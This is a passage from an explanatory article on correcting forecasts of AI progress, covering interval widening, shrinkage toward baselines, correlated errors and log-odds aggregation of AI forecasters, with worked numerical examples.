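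Simulated worlds could supply more outcomes. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, give forecasters a report on a computer strategy game at turn 60 and ask about later turns, up to turn 270. The computer then plays on and produces the answers immediately. It could also replay the same game many times to show how often two events happen together. So far, Lee and colleagues score each question separately, so their results don't test correlations. Skill at forecasting a game with fixed rules also may not carry over to forecasting AI progress.

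### Widening the ranges

If replays show that a forecaster's 80% intervals contained the outcome only 60% of the time, the simplest correction is to widen them. If the errors follow a bell curve and the best guesses are right on average, each interval should be about 1.5 times as wide.

Widening a forecast's range doesn't fix a best guess that is consistently too high or too low. In one analysis that Lee and colleagues describe, an AI model forecast how much money each civilization in the game would have. At the longest horizons, about half of the outcomes fell below the lower bound of the model's range, when only 10% should have. The range needed to move down, and widening it equally in both directions would have added mostly useless width at the top.

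Making each forecast less certain can make the joint forecast more certain. Suppose a forecaster decides she has been overconfident and cuts her probability of a large gain in each of five skills from 80% to 70%. If she treats the skills as independent, her joint probability falls from 33% to 17%, so she is now more confident that at least one skill will fall short. If her past errors tended to be in the same direction, the better correction is to add uncertainty about their common cause, such as the pace of research. This gives more probability to all the gains arriving early or all arriving late.

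### Moving towards a baseline

Another correction is to move the forecast part of the way towards a simple baseline, such as no change or the average past trend. Statisticians call this shrinkage:

new forecast = w × original forecast + (1 − w) × baseline

Averaging a forecast with a baseline helps when both contain some information and their errors are not too closely related. Suppose the original forecast of a benchmark score has a typical error of 10 points, the baseline has a typical error of 20, both are unbiased, and their errors are uncorrelated. The best average then puts 80% of the weight on the original and has a typical error of 8.9 points, so the baseline improves the forecast even though it is twice as inaccurate.

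Suppose progress has sped up and the baseline is 40 points too low on average, in addition to its usual errors. With the same weights, the typical error rises to 12 points, and the forecaster would do better ignoring the baseline. In this example, shrinkage makes the forecast worse once the baseline's bias exceeds about 22 points.

Forecasts based on old baselines can look accurate for a long time before they fail. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. It takes 50 years on average to occur, and until it does, people who say 0% have a better record than people who say 2%. There is an 82% chance that the first ten years will pass without one. A forecaster who concludes from such a record that "nothing much changes" will be wrong in the year the catastrophe happens, when accuracy matters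 most.

Forecasters who relied on an old pace of AI progress have already been wrong. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, the pace has been 0.69 units a year since April 2024, compared with 0.35 before. Someone who shrank the newer pace halfway towards the older one would have forecast 0.52 units a year. After four years at the newer pace, this forecast would be about a year behind actual progress, but if the faster growth was temporary, the shrinkage would have made the forecast more accurate.

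Replays can help a forecaster choose how much history to use. Farmer and Lafond found that their forecast errors kept falling as they used more history, up to 16 years, which suggests that cost trends are fairly stable. Histories of up to 35 years gave similar results, though only five technologies had records that long. An AI forecaster can compare short and long histories in the same way. The baseline is probably out of date if short histories give smaller errors, or if it has recently missed in the same direction on most benchmarks.

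### When to move away from the middle

Sometimes correcting a forecast means making it more extreme. Suppose an event would have a 50% chance without further evidence, and two forecasters each say 70% after studying different evidence. Their average is 70%, but someone who had seen both sets of evidence should say about 84%. If both had read the same report, 70% would be right.

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested ways of combining AI forecasters on ForecastBench questions. One of their rules adds up log-odds (the logarithm of the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't):

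log-odds of the combined forecast = w₁ × log-odds of forecast 1 + w₂ × log-odds of forecast 2

Two forecasts of 70% combine to give 84% if both weights are 1, 70% if the weights add up to 1, and something closer to 50% if they add up to less. Past questions determine the weights, so nobody has to decide in advance whether to shrink a forecast or make it more extreme.

A simpler rule, a weighted average of the probabilities, also did well when Peng and colleagues learned its weights from past questions. In 11 of 16 groups of models, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model. This result reflects the best of many pairs in each group, so a forecaster who had to choose a pair in advance might do less well.

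People who forecast AI capabilities often use the same benchmark charts and company announcements, so their agreement is usually a weak reason to make a forecast more extreme than their average. Shared sources can also bias corrections. If forecasters move their estimates for coding, planning and running costs towards baselines from the same outdated period, all three will be wrong in the same direction.
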